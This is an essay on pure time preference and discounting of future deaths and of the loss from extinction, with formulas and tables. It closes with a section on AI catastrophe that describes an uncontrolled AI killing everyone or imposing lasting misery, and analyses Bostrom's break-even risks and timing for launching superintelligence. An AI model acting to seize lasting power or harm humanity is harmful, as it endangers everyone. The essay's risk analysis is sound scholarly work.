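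The date affected participants' choices, which supports future bias. On a strictly neutral view, it should make no difference, since the same pain and the same memories are at stake either way. But someone who gave past pain no weight would always choose the ten forgotten hours once they were over, because only the memory could still hurt her. Two-thirds of the participants didn't choose them. Most people therefore still seem to give past pain some weight, unless they simply dislike having gaps in their memory.

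Dread complicates the future version in the same way. A patient who has to wait for ten hours of agony may choose the shorter treatment partly so that she has less to fear. An official can count dread and bad memories as separate harms, but neither is a reason to think that the pain itself matters less because of when it happens.

These experiments barely affect Greene's claim about near bias, because they compare the past with the future, while δ compares one future date with another. Someone could be delighted that her surgery is over and still give equal weight to strangers' deaths in 2050 and 2326. The astronaut case does undermine the stronger version of the claim, that people become neutral about time as soon as they think about somebody else. Neither experiment involved a death, so we can't learn much from them about harms to lifetime goodness.

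### What the experts recommend

For the 2018 article *Discounting Disentangled*, Moritz Drupp and colleagues surveyed economists who had published on discounting and asked them for each component of the Ramsey formula separately. About 180 of them recommended a value for δ, the rate of pure time preference. The average was 1.1%, the median was 0.5%, the most common answer was zero, and the highest was 8%.

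Zero is the most popular value of δ among economists, but a minority who favour much higher rates pull the average up to about 1%. The choice of summary matters over long periods. The 10,000 deaths in 2326 count for about 376 at a rate of 1.1%, and about 2,240 at 0.5%.

Another problem with averaging rates is that it gives most of the influence to those who recommend high rates. Suppose half of a panel recommends zero and the other half 2.2%. At the average rate of 1.1%, a life in 300 years has a weight of about 0.04. But the average of the weights the two halves would give that life is about 0.5, because one half counts it in full. Someone who thinks each half is equally likely to be right should arguably use the average weight.

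The economists were much closer together on the overall social discount rate. Their median was 2%, and more than three-quarters found that figure acceptable. Frikk Nesje and colleagues later put similar questions to philosophers and reported the same median in 2023. The title of their article says that the two groups agree on climate policy "but for different reasons", and those reasons matter for deaths. If two people both set η at 1, one can reach 2% with a δ of zero and growth of 2%, and the other with a δ of 1% and growth of 1%. They will recommend the same carbon tax but disagree about the waste store, where the growth term drops out.

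The economists' figures deserve some respect, since economists have thought about the subject for longer than anyone else. But their special expertise is in growth, risk and returns on capital. An economist who answers 3% when asked whether a later death matters less has to justify that answer as much as anyone else would.

### What governments do

The British Treasury's Green Book, its guide to appraising public spending, gives an unusually explicit breakdown of its discount rate. In the 2022 edition, the standard rate is 3.5% a year, made up of 0.5% for pure time preference, 1% for the risk of catastrophe, and 2% for growth, with η set at 1. The rate starts to fall after 30 years and eventually reaches 1%.

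The Treasury's 1% allowance for catastrophe is ten times Stern's allowance for extinction. If it were the yearly probability of human extinction, humanity would have a 63% chance of dying out within a century. But the Treasury also includes upheavals that would wipe out a particular project's benefits without killing everyone. That may be sensible for a new railway, but 1% is much too high for the leak from the waste store, which would do harm if anyone still lived nearby.

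For risks to life and health, the Green Book instead uses a rate that starts at 1.5% and also falls with time. This rate leaves out the growth term, as Broome recommended for life saving. At this rate, the leak's 10,000 deaths count as about 590, so the government should seal the store. At the standard rate they would count as about 14, and the government should buy the hospital equipment.

For a problem like this one, the most important decision in the British system is whether an analyst counts the deaths as health effects or as monetary costs, not the 0.5% rate of pure time preference.

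Graham and colleagues quote the Treasury's earlier explanation for pure time preference, which is that people like to have goods and services sooner and to leave costs to later generations. Their survey casts doubt on the second half of this claim. People may well want goods and services sooner, but most of the British adults surveyed did not want to favour themselves over their grandchildren's generation.

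American guidance takes its discount rates from financial markets and sets no official value for δ, the rate of pure time preference. The 2003 version of Circular A-4, the White House budget office's instructions for analysing regulations, uses 3%, roughly what savers earned on government bonds, and 7%, the average return on private capital. A November 2023 revision replaced both with 2% and lowered the rate further for the distant future. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke the revision and bring back the 2003 version.

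The January 2025 return from 2% to 3% cuts the weight of the deaths from the leak by about 95%, though nothing about the victims changed. The 2003 version acknowledges that later citizens can't take part in the decision. It lets agencies add a calculation at a lower but still positive rate when a rule affects future generations.

An agency can discount future deaths less without changing its official rate if it lets the monetary value it assigns to a life rise over time. If it discounts money at 3% and assumes that people will pay 1.5% more each year for the same protection, the effect is close to discounting lives at 1.5%. Two agencies with the same official rate can therefore give later deaths very different weights because they assume different growth rates, and few readers will look for that assumption.

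### Do regulators discount lives or money?

American regulators put a dollar value on lives because they have to compare the lives a policy would save with its cost. Trachtenberg, a legal scholar, gives the example of extra crossing guards who cost $100 million a year. If they save twenty lives a year, hiring them is worthwhile only if a life is worth at least $5 million, and a more accurate estimate of their wages can't show whether it is.

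Sunstein and Rowell think discounting future deaths is less troubling than it sounds, because regulators derive the value of a life from what people pay to avoid small risks. If people will typically pay $100 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, then 100,000 of them will together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. If the risk is twenty years away, each of them could set aside about $55 today at 3% interest and have the $100 when it is needed. A regulator who uses the $55 figure is therefore discounting money, without judging that a person's life will be worth less at sixty than at forty.

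For people alive now, this is a good defence. *Valuing Future Risks to Life* (Cropper and Sussman, 1990) reaches the same conclusion from a model of how someone would spread her spending over her life. She would discount what she is willing to pay for protection at age forty by the rate at which she trades this year's spending for next year's. A regulator who uses that rate respects a choice she would make about her own money and risks.

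A victim of the leak in 2326 isn't alive today, so she has no money and can't make a choice for the government to respect. Nobody can ask her what she would pay to prevent the leak, and she doesn't get the money the government saves by not sealing the store. The legal scholar Richard Revesz argued in 1999 that discounting is defensible for a delayed harm to a living person but not for harm to someone in a later generation.

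Economists have two ways to extend the argument to her. Cropper and Sussman suppose that each generation cares about its children, who care about theirs. In their model, the amount a living person will pay to protect a descendant is what the descendant would expect to pay, discounted at the rate at which each generation gives up its own spending to leave a bequest. This approach again relies on kinship, but puts a market price on it. It describes how much the living would pay and leaves open whether that is enough. Cropper and Sussman also mention counting future generations' preferences separately, but then someone has to decide how much weight to give them.

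Cropper and Portney base their argument on investment returns instead. They think it is hard to avoid discounting the monetary value of saving lives later, even with no pure time preference, as long as money can compensate people for a change in their risk of dying, the resources have other uses, and capital earns a positive return. A planner could then set up a compensation fund, like the one Parfit discussed, rather than remove the risk.

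They share Parfit's worry that the compensation may never arrive. The condition that money can make up for the risk is just as doubtful. Suppose the 10,000 victims come from a city of ten million. Each resident then faces a one-in-1,000 risk and might accept it for a large enough payment. But if the leak kills everyone in a town of 10,000, no payment could compensate them, because nobody will be alive to spend it. We can't infer what a person would accept in exchange for certain death from the $100 she pays to avoid a tiny risk.

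Extinction is the extreme case of the town, with no survivors who could inherit the fund.

Cropper and Portney point out that an agency can avoid putting prices on lives if it has a fixed budget that it can spend only on saving them, because it can then compare how many life-years each programme would save. It still has to decide how to weigh life-years in different generations, but it has to state that weight openly. An official who would be embarrassed to publish that one life in 2326 equals 1/7,000 of a life today may have reason to question the 3% rate she was using for money.

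Sunstein and Rowell's slogan about discounting money is therefore correct for many regulations, such as asbestos rules that protect today's workers. It is irrelevant to people not yet born, whom they leave to a separate analysis.

### Reading a δ off people's behaviour

Many economists distrust surveys and prefer to look at what people do with their own money. Interest rates have the advantage of reflecting decisions by people who had something to lose. But an interest rate combines δ with other factors, so estimating δ from it requires knowing all the others.

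Suppose capital returns 5% a year and consumption grows at 2%. If η is 1, the Ramsey formula gives a δ of 3%, and the 10,000 deaths in 2326 would count for fewer than two present deaths. If η is 2, δ is 1% and they would count for about 505. If η is 2.5, δ is zero and they would count for all 10,000. All three answers fit the same return and growth rate, so an economist can choose between them only with evidence, or a moral judgement, about how fast extra consumption loses its value.

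Individual behaviour is no easier to interpret. In one of Cropper and Sussman's calculations, everyone has a pure rate of time preference of 5% and can save at 5% interest but can't borrow. A forty-year-old man discounts later protection at 5%. An eighteen-year-old discounts it at 12.4%, because he is poor now and can't borrow against the higher income he expects later. An observer who took 12.4% to be the young man's pure rate of time preference would arrive at more than twice the true figure.

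Market interest rates are also affected by taxes, risk and ignorance, and most of the people who matter can't take part in the markets that set them. A person who will live in 2326 can't lend, borrow or bid up the price of a safer waste store, so interest rates reflect her interests only to the extent that people alive today care about them.

Better data could fix some of these problems. Researchers could tell respondents that both rescues are certain to work, that nobody else will help, and that the two groups are equally old and equally well off, and then check that the respondents believed it. If most people still preferred to save 100 now rather than 110 in a century, that would weaken the neutralists' main argument, which is that a date alone obviously can't justify a lower weight, though their view could still be true.

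But even a unanimous preference wouldn't by itself justify discounting future deaths, for the reason Parfit gave about voters. The people in 2326 could still ask why their deaths count for less, and they would have no reason to accept "because that is what we all prefer" as an answer.

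## How much of the loss from extinction a discount rate removes

Suppose a catastrophe could kill everyone this year. How much a positive δ takes off the loss depends on the future people would otherwise have had. The easiest case is one in which the population stays constant and people are always as well off as they are now. Let W be everyone's total well-being in a year, and let h be the hazard rate from all other causes. Since δ and h add, a year that lies t years ahead counts for W · e^(−(δ + h)t), and adding up all the years gives

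V = ∫ W · e^(−(δ + h)t) dt = W / (δ + h)

For a total utilitarian, V is the whole loss from extinction, including the lives it prevents. Dividing V by W expresses this loss in years of present well-being, so a loss of 100 equals the well-being of eight billion people over a century at today's level.

The table uses an h of 0.1% a year. To separate the two parts of the loss, it also assumes that everyone would otherwise live to eighty and that there are the same number of people at every age, so people alive now have forty years left on average. Losses are in years of present well-being.

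| δ | Whole loss | Remaining lives of people now alive | Lives of later people | Share of the whole loss that δ removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 39 | 961 | 0% |
| 0.5% | 167 | 34 | 132 | 83% |
| 1% | 91 | 30 | 60 | 91% |
| 3% | 32 | 20 | 12 | 97% |

A constant δ keeps V below W/δ, however long humanity might last. If h fell from 0.1% to one in a million a year, humanity's expected survival would rise from 1,000 years to a million, and V would grow a thousandfold for a planner who doesn't discount. With a δ of 1%, V would grow only from 91 to 100 times W. Arguments for preventing extinction that rely on astronomical numbers of people in the distant future therefore fail at any constant positive δ, unless the population keeps growing.

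The remaining loss is still very large. At a δ of 1%, it equals 91 years of present well-being, which is about 727 billion years of life, or nine billion lives of eighty years. Later people account for twice as much of this loss as people now alive. The two groups' shares are equal at a δ of about 1.9%, and at 3% most of the loss falls on people who already exist.

The choice of δ matters much less to someone who holds a person-affecting view. She counts only the loss in the third column, which falls by about half as δ rises from zero to 3%. Leaving out later people removes 96% of the undiscounted loss.

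Beard and Kaczmarek suggest that someone who cares only about people now alive should discount at the yearly death rate, about 0.8%, instead of the rate of extinction. That would put the loss at 125 years of present well-being, three times the true figure of about forty. The estimate is too high because a constant death rate implies that a fifth of today's population will still be alive in 200 years.

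A small δ can also reverse a decision about a tiny risk. Suppose a government can either save 100 hospital patients who each have forty years left to live or reduce this year's risk of extinction by one in a billion. Without pure time preference, reducing the risk is worth about 8,000 years of life and saving the patients about 3,900. At a δ of 1%, reducing the risk is worth about 730 years and saving the patients about 3,200. The two options are equally good at a δ of only 0.11%.

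### A growing population

If the population grows at a rate n, total well-being grows with it, and the formula becomes

V = W / (δ + h − n)

This works only if n is less than δ + h. If growth (n) is 0.5% and h is 0.1%, V is 167 years when δ is 1% and 1,000 years when δ is 0.5%. When δ is 0.4% or less, each year adds at least as much as the year before, so the sum is infinite.

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) derives the same condition for a family line that doesn't discount, which matches Chichilnisky and colleagues' result for whole populations. It also considers planners who care partly about average well-being. For a planner who cares only about the average, population growth does not appear in the formula.

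But exponential growth can't continue forever. If the population grew by 0.5% a year for 10,000 years, people would together weigh about a thousand times as much as the Sun. A constant discount rate eventually outpaces any growth slower than exponential. If total well-being rose by its present amount every century, V would be 11,000 years of present well-being without pure time preference and about 174 years at a δ of 1%.

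### When the discount levels off

The defences of δ based on kinship and on nearness in time both support a weight that stops falling. Suppose the weight of a future life falls at a rate k towards a floor, a. With a constant population,

V = W × [a/h + (1 − a)/(k + h)]

The first term is the fraction a of the undiscounted loss, so this kind of discount can never remove more than 1 − a of that loss. Suppose k is 1.5%. If h is 0.1%, the floor of 1/500 that Mogensen suggested makes little difference, raising V from 62.5 to about 64 years of present well-being. But if h is one in a million, it raises V from 67 to over 2,000 years. A floor of one half, which is compatible with saving the nearer town in Lloyd's missile case, raises V to 531 years if h is 0.1% and to about half a million years if h is one in a million.

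Knowing only that a discount rate falls towards zero is not enough to work out how bad extinction would be, because such a rate may or may not restore the large values of V. Suppose the rate is 2% now, 1% in fifty years and 0.2% in 450 years, so that the weight after t years is 50/(50 + t). If h is 0.1%, V is about 130 years. Reducing h a thousandfold raises V only to about 466 years, though V grows without limit as h approaches zero. If the rate instead starts at 4% and falls in the same proportions, V can never exceed fifty years, even if humanity is certain to survive for ever.

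### Background risk and the risk being decided on

Stern's 0.1% covers only risks that climate policy doesn't affect, so it makes sense to multiply the benefits of cutting emissions by the chance that people will be alive to enjoy them. If an asteroid kills everyone in 2100, for example, cutting emissions makes no difference after that.

A risk that depends on the decision needs different treatment. Beard and Kaczmarek, following the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, say that a planner should evaluate it "at cost", by counting all the well-being that extinction would prevent. An act with a one-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone this year has an expected loss of V/1,000. That is a year of present well-being at a δ of zero, 33 days at 1% and 12 days at 3%. If an analyst instead adds the risk to the discount rate for both options, the future looks less valuable whether or not the government goes ahead,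 and the comparison leaves out the main reason for refusing.

The same mistake can hide the benefit of a safety programme. Suppose a programme permanently reduces the yearly risk of extinction from 0.1% to 0.09%. This raises V by 111 years of present well-being if δ is zero, and by about 0.83 years if δ is 1%. An analyst who uses Stern's 0.1% both with and without the programme will conclude that it does nothing.

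In *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, the philosopher Kian Mintz-Woo argues that a planner can legitimately turn the risk of an event into a discount only when her model leaves the event out and what follows the event has the same value whatever she decides now. When she compares two policies, the possibility of the event then contributes the same amount to both and cancels. For example, if there is a 10% chance of extinction by some date, and one policy produces 10 units of well-being and another 8 if humanity survives, the first is better by 90% of 2, or 1.8 units, whatever value she gives extinction.

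But that convenience disappears when the choice affects whether humanity survives, because the value of extinction no longer cancels. The planner also can't borrow a rate from another problem. Mintz-Woo's sample rate for climate policy, for example, is 0.12%, made up of 0.1% for extinction, 0.01% for the chance that people leave Earth, and 0.01% for the chance that they live in habitats that protect them from the climate. People in space might not care about emissions on Earth, but a calculation about extinction has to include their futures, because they would die, or never live at all, if humanity died out first.

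Broome objects that a planner should list the possible outcomes and their probabilities instead of hiding them in a discount rate. Mintz-Woo replies that both methods give the same results and that modellers can remember what the rate represents. That reply is reasonable for a model of carbon taxes that runs to 2100. For extinction, Broome's approach is better, because the planner has to separate the risks she can change from those she can't.

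Like Greaves, Broome objects that a discounter's judgements depend on when she makes them, since someone living before Caesar's wars would count the World Wars as less bad than Caesar's. Mintz-Woo answers that the earlier person would be discounting for the chance that her choices made no difference to the later wars, whereas we know those wars happened. This answer defends h but not δ, because she would still discount at δ even if she knew exactly what would happen.

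Mintz-Woo's principle applies mainly where planners can assign probabilities, which he thinks may be possible for the next 50 to 100 years. He tentatively suggests keeping the same rate for later periods, when the probabilities are unknown. Doing so can badly underestimate V. Suppose h is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. If the planner discounts at the average, 0.505%, V is about 198 years of present well-being. But humanity can expect to last 100 years in one case and 10,000 in the other, so the average of V over the two cases is 5,050. Most of this comes from the safer case, because humanity lasts longer in it. At a δ of 1%, averaging V over the two cases raises it only from 66 to about 75.

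Beard and Kaczmarek add that a planner who dislikes risk or ambiguity might discount by more than the probability of extinction. She would then undervalue projects that pay off only if humanity survives. But if she dislikes risk, she presumably also has an extra reason to prevent extinction, and a higher discount rate works against doing so.

### When the danger never ends

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that people who think extinction is likely should often place a lower value on reducing the risk. He starts with a simple model by the philosopher Toby Ord, in which every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. A century's value counts only if humanity survives that century, so the expected value of the future, including the present century, is v(1 − r)/r. This is 4v if the risk is 20% a century, and 999v if it is 0.1%.

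In this model, halving this century's risk is worth half a century's value whether the risk is 20% or 2%. If humanity survives this century, this century and the future together are worth five centuries at 20% risk and fifty at 2%. Halving the risk therefore saves ten percentage points of five centuries in the first case and one point of fifty in the second. Removing a fixed number of percentage points, however, is worth ten times as much when the risk is 2%. The usual argument for pessimists fails even with faster growth. If the value of a century grows with the square of its number, reducing a 20% risk by a tenth this century is worth only 4.5 present centuries.

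Thorstad thinks the best way to reconcile a high present risk with an astronomically valuable future is to suppose that the danger will soon pass. If the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth about sixteen centuries. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the same reduction is worth 0.4 centuries. Thorstad doubts that there is enough evidence to expect a short period of danger followed by such a large fall in risk. Humanity may become wiser, but its technology may also become more dangerous.

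All these results come from a model without pure time preference, and a positive δ changes them considerably. A risk of 20% a century is about 0.22% a year. If that risk lasts for ever, V is about 448 years of present well-being. If it falls to 0.1% a century after 200 years, V is about 64,000 years. With a δ of 1% a year, V is 82 years in the first case and 83 in the second. Whether the danger ends hardly affects V at that rate, because the planner gives the safe centuries so little weight.

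Pure time preference also makes it more valuable to halve a high risk than a low one, as most people would expect. When the planner can reduce only this year's hazard by a fraction f, she gains

f × h × W / (δ + h)

If δ is zero, h cancels, which is Thorstad's result. If δ is 1%, halving this year's share of a 20% risk per century is about nine times as valuable as halving this year's share of a 2% risk, because the total value of the future is nearly the same in both cases and halving the larger risk prevents a greater chance of losing it.

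Growiec and Prettner reach a conclusion similar to Thorstad's by asking how rational people would respond to danger. They argue that having children can partly make up for the risk of one's own death, but not for the risk of human extinction. People who acknowledge a greater extinction risk will therefore be more impatient and have less incentive to invest in preventing it. The incentive does fall for an investment that removes a fixed amount of risk, but only slightly for anyone who already discounts steeply. Raising h from 0.1% to 0.2% halves V when δ is zero, but lowers it by only 3% when δ is 3%.

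### Why growth gives no reason to discount

The social discount rate adds a growth term to δ because later people will be richer and benefit less from a further dollar. As Broome pointed out, that term doesn't apply when the loss is a death, and extinction leaves no richer people to receive the dollar. Discounting the loss from extinction at Nordhaus's social rate of 5%, instead of the 1% he allows for pure time preference, would wrongly reduce V from about 91 to 20 years of present well-being.

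If prosperity makes later lives better, it should increase the loss from extinction. Suppose average well-being would have grown by 0.3% a year. Like population growth, this reduces the denominator of the formula, so at a δ of 1%, V rises from 91 to 125 years. Someone who gives priority to the worse off might place less weight on these improvements, but she would need to apply that priority to well-being itself rather than use a discount rate meant for money.

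In *Discounting, Climate Change, and the Ecological Fallacy*, Rendall (2019) argues that when a catastrophe leaves survivors in poverty, we can't discount their losses merely because future people are richer on average. Suppose there is a 99% chance that people in a century will be seven times as rich as we are, and a 1% chance that a disaster will leave them with a fifth of what we have. If η is 1, an extra dollar does one-seventh as much good in the first case as it does now, and five times as much in the second. An analyst who values every future dollar according to average future income will therefore undervalue help that arrives after the disaster by a factor of about 35.

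Rendall illustrates the mistake with a patient called Bill. A health service mistakenly plans to spare Bill a thousand days of severe pain instead of giving ten million healthy young adults a chocolate containing a vaccine. There is a one-in-100 chance that a virus will mutate and, without the vaccine, kill them all. If Bill doesn't report the error, 100,000 of them will die in expectation, and if the virus mutates, its victims will be worse off than he is. He would be wrong to keep quiet on the grounds that the others are much better off than he is on average.

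Rendall applies this to a 1% chance that climate change permanently impoverishes humanity. If three billion people lived in each century for another 100,000 years, the expected number of people impoverished would be thirty billion. He thinks we may disregard small benefits to people who will be much better off whatever we do, but not losses like these.

Rendall's argument removes the growth term, but a large enough δ could still remove most of the loss. Thirty billion victims spread evenly over 100,000 years amount to 300,000 a year, and at a δ of 1% they count for only about as much as thirty million deaths today. Rendall thinks a preference for our own generation could not justify discounting such a catastrophe away, but that conclusion depends on the limits he places on partiality, not on the point about averages.

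### Survival compared with a better future

Ord has drawn attention to some long-term comparisons that don't depend on δ. The formula shows that if two policies each multiply the value of the whole future by a fixed factor, discounting changes the size of both gains but not their ratio. Raising the chance of surviving this year from 98% to 99% increases the expected value of the future by about 1.02%. That is a larger gain than making every later year 0.5% better, whether δ is zero, 5% or a rate that declines. This holds only if both changes begin at the same time, though that needn't be now.

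Beard and Kaczmarek defend pure time preference by claiming that it only slightly weakens our obligation to prevent extinction, and that it makes this obligation far more important than the obligation to maximise future well-being. The first claim is hard to accept if missing lives count, since a δ of 1% removes 91% of the loss in the basic case. The remaining 9% may still justify a great deal of prevention, but far less than the undiscounted loss would.

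For the second part, the table compares a one-percentage-point reduction in this year's extinction risk with three ways of making the future better. It again uses a constant population and an h of 0.1%, and gives the gains in years of present well-being.

| Change | Gain at δ = 0 | Gain at δ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce this year's extinction risk by one percentage point | 10 | 0.91 |
| Make every year 1% better, starting now | 10 | 0.91 |
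| Make every year 1% better, starting in 500 years | 6.1 | 0.004 |
| Make the next fifty years 1% better | 0.49 | 0.38 |

Beard and Kaczmarek are right about improvements that begin much later. Without pure time preference, reducing the risk is less than twice as good as the improvement that starts in 500 years, but at a δ of 1% it is about 245 times as good. Their claim fails for an improvement that starts now and lasts, because discounting shrinks both gains together. Discounting favours an improvement whose benefits come in the next fifty years, because it reduces the value of survival from about twenty times that of the improvement to a little over twice.

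The claim also fails for a choice they discuss, whether to hurry towards "technological maturity", a state in which our descendants settle other planets and live far better lives. Suppose nearly all the future's value comes after humanity reaches that state. Getting there a year later then reduces V by a fraction roughly equal to δ + h. Without pure time preference, a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than about 0.1 percentage points. At a δ of 1%, it has to reduce the risk by about 1.1 points, and at 3% by about 3.1. A higher δ therefore favours speed when the choice is between reaching that future sooner and reaching it more safely, although it also makes it less worthwhile for people today to give up their own well-being to get there sooner.

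## What discounting does to the case against risking an AI catastrophe

An AI system that people can't control might kill everyone, or it might leave them alive in conditions worse than death. The possible losses are the deaths of people now alive, the lives that never begin, and the misery of people living under a lasting bad outcome. Discounting reduces the weight of the deaths much less than that of the other two losses.

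If the catastrophe comes in twenty years, a death then keeps about 82% of its weight at a δ of 1%, and about 55% at 3%. Someone who thinks AI could kill billions of people by 2046 can therefore accept a δ of 1% and lose less than a fifth of the part of her case that rests on those deaths. But most of the future lives the catastrophe would prevent, and most of any lasting misery it caused, would come centuries later, so the same rate would discount them much more.

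The table uses the assumptions behind the extinction formula V = W/(δ + h), with a constant population, lives of eighty years, and a yearly extinction risk of 0.1% from other causes. In the misery rows, everyone's life is as bad as lives today are good. The figures are in years of present well-being and leave out the good lives that the misery would replace.

| Loss from a catastrophe in twenty years | δ = 0 | δ = 1% | δ = 3% |
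|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining lives of people alive at the time | 39 | 25 | 11 |
| Lives that never begin | 961 | 49 | 7 |
| Misery with a 0.1% yearly chance of ending | 1,000 | 74 | 18 |
| Misery with a 0.001% yearly chance of ending | 100,000 | 82 | 18 |

At a δ of 1%, the first row keeps only 64% of its value, because the victims would have lived their lost years after 2046. The missing lives keep about 5%. In the last two rows, the same rate makes a regime expected to last 100,000 years only about a tenth worse than one expected to last 1,000. A neutral planner thinks it is a hundred times worse, so she has much more reason than a planner who discounts to stop any AI system or government from making its power permanent.

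### Two kinds of harm

A sudden extinction might cause almost no hedonic harm, but it would do enormous harm to the lifetime goodness of billions of people. The loss of future lives is neither kind of harm, because people who are never born can't feel pain or have their lives cut short. Lasting misery does both kinds of harm to everyone who lives through it.

The mixed rule, which discounts pain but counts deaths in full, does especially badly here. Suppose a forty-year-old in 2326 has forty good years ahead of her, and an AI system could either kill her painlessly or keep her alive for those forty years in misery as intense as her happiness would have been. A planner who follows the rule at an annual discount rate of 1% counts her death as a loss of forty good years, but counts the misery, including the happiness it replaces, as a loss of about three. The planner would therefore choose the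 misery, although it is worse for the woman, who is the only person affected.

If she instead counts the misery in full because it ruins a whole life, the rule again discounts nothing. The distinction between the two harms is no reason to worry less about lasting misery than about extinction.

A strict person-affecting view ignores the lives that extinction would prevent, but it also ignores the misery of anyone whose existence depends on the choice. Few people can accept ignoring that misery, and many think instead that creating a miserable person is bad, while failing to create a happy one is not. On that view, lasting misery is far worse than extinction, and a positive δ narrows the gap by giving later misery less weight.

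### From astronomical waste to existing people

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has analysed the choice between speed and safety from two very different starting points. His 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* is about what humanity loses by developing technology slowly, counting everyone who could ever live. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), he summarises the earlier paper as showing that even very long delays can be best if they lower existential risk.

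The case against risking an AI catastrophe depends heavily on temporal neutrality. Suppose humanity could have a billion good years once it has the right technology. A year's delay loses a billionth of them, while each percentage point of extinction risk loses a hundredth in expectation. A neutral planner should therefore accept a delay of up to ten million years to lower the risk by one percentage point. For a planner with a δ of 1%, each year of delay loses about 1% of the discounted future, so she should wait only about one year.

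In his 2026 paper, Bostrom considers only what would be best for people who already exist, and leaves the analysis that includes future generations for later work. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that served human interests might cure ageing and most diseases.

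In his simplest case, people have an average of forty years left without superintelligence. If it goes well, their yearly risk of dying falls to that of a healthy twenty-year-old and stays there, which gives them about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Building it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the probability that everyone dies. The break-even risk is about 97%.

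With discounting at 1% a year, forty years count as 33 and 1,400 years count as 100, so the break-even risk is 67%. The table gives the results at several rates, assuming life is no better after superintelligence than before. The middle columns assume everyone lives for exactly forty or 1,400 more years. The last column uses Bostrom's assumption that people face the same chance of dying every year, with forty and 1,400 years as the averages.

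| δ | 40 years count as | 1,400 years count as | Break-even risk, fixed lifespans | Break-even risk, constant death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 1,400 | 97% | 97% |
| 1% | 33 | 100 | 67% | 69% |
| 3% | 23 | 33 | 30% | 44% |
| 5% | 17 | 20 | 14% | 32% |

Discounting supports caution here because the years lost in a catastrophe come sooner than the years gained from success. A catastrophe takes away the next forty years, which keep most of their weight, while success adds 1,360 years after those forty. At a 3% discount rate, the added years are together worth only about ten years now.

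The last column fits the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for a world where safety never improves. With no discounting, launching at once is best at a 95% risk but not at 99%. At a δ of 3%, it is best at a 20% risk but not at 50%. The fixed-lifespan figures are simpler to follow, but at a δ of 5% they would make a 20% risk too high, while in the paper's model that risk is still acceptable.

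This δ applies within a person's own life, so the model avoids some of the difficulties of discounting other generations. But a government that applied a single rate to everyone would still impose it on people whose own rates differ.

Discounting also makes old and young people disagree much more. With fixed lifespans and no discounting, someone with ten years left should accept a risk of up to 99%, and someone with sixty years left up to 96%. At a δ of 3%, these limits fall to 74% and 17%. Bostrom expects the old and the sick to favour an earlier launch for much the same reason, and adds that giving priority to the worse off would usually favour it too.

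### How long to wait

The choice need not be between launching now and never launching. In Bostrom's timing model, safety research lowers the risk at a steady rate while people go on dying from other causes. His solution amounts to launching once the risk of catastrophe has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + δ + r)

Here m₀ is the present yearly death rate (2.5%), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (about 0.07%), and r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, p* is about 19% with no discounting and 15% when δ is 3%. A higher δ makes the denominator larger and so lowers p*, which means people should wait for a safer launch.

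The next table shows results from the paper for an initial risk of 50%, assuming life after the launch is no better than life before it.

| Yearly fall in risk | δ = 0 | δ = 1.5% | δ = 3% | δ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | 3 years | 29 years | 56 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 10.4 years | 11.3 years | 12.5 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 4.0 years |

In these results, discounting never shortens the wait, and it has a large effect only when safety research is slow. When research is fast, waiting a few years removes most of the risk and sacrifices little, whatever weight people give to the distant future.

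For the people whose interests the model counts, some of the longest recommended delays amount to never launching. If the initial risk is 80% and falls by only 0.1% a year, the best choice is to launch at once when δ is zero and to wait 612 years when δ is 3%. At the model's death rate, fewer than 2,000 of today's eight billion people would still be alive after 612 years.

If superintelligence would also make life better, discounting can favour an earlier launch, because impatient people want the better life to start soon. Bostrom says this happens when the improvement is large enough, but his formula implies that it also depends on how quickly safety improves. When life becomes twice as good, discounting brings the launch forward only if the risk falls by more than about 2.4% a year. In his results, raising the discount rate δ from 1.5% to 5% shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7 for a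 50% risk falling by 10% a year, but lengthens it from 21.9 years to 31.4 for an 80% risk falling by 1% a year.

Making a delay less deadly has a similar effect. If medicine gave people very long lives before anyone launched superintelligence, few of them would die during a delay. Bostrom finds that people with a low discount rate would then be willing to wait a long time for the risk to become very small. The main drawback of waiting would be that the better life came later, so a higher δ would favour an earlier launch.

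His more detailed models assume that extra years of life are worth less to someone who already has many, and that safety research speeds up once developers have the finished system to study. In many of them, the best choice is to pause for months or a few years once the system is finished. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", though he denies that the models by themselves support any particular policy.

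### Objections to counting only existing people

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström objects that the conclusions of Bostrom's paper depend on leaving out everyone who might live later. He thinks Bostrom's statement that he is only exploring one perspective works as a "deniability clause". Readers may remember the case for speed and forget the restriction. Häggström says the thought of policymakers reading the paper gives him nightmares.

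Bostrom answered similar complaints in a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, an online forum where people debate AI risk. He said he wouldn't defend the person-affecting stance as correct, or as the one he endorses all things considered. He thinks it could be one part of a more plausible view, and that philosophers can usefully work out what each part implies. He added that his earlier papers had worked out the implications of the opposite stance.

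That is a good defence of doing the calculation, but the surgery comparison works only if we take the person-affecting stance. A failed operation kills one patient, but a failed launch would also prevent everyone who might have lived later from existing. Readers who care about those people have a good reason to reject the comparison, even if Bostrom's arithmetic is correct.

Even people who count only the living may object that the model measures the wrong thing. Jan Kulveit, another participant in the LessWrong discussion, argues that ordinary people want not only healthy years but also for their children to be happy, for the world not to end, and to live in a world they can understand. Bostrom replies that concern for children favours a later launch, while concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one. He also thinks AI could help people understand the world. He says the wish for humanity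 to survive belongs in the separate analysis he postponed.

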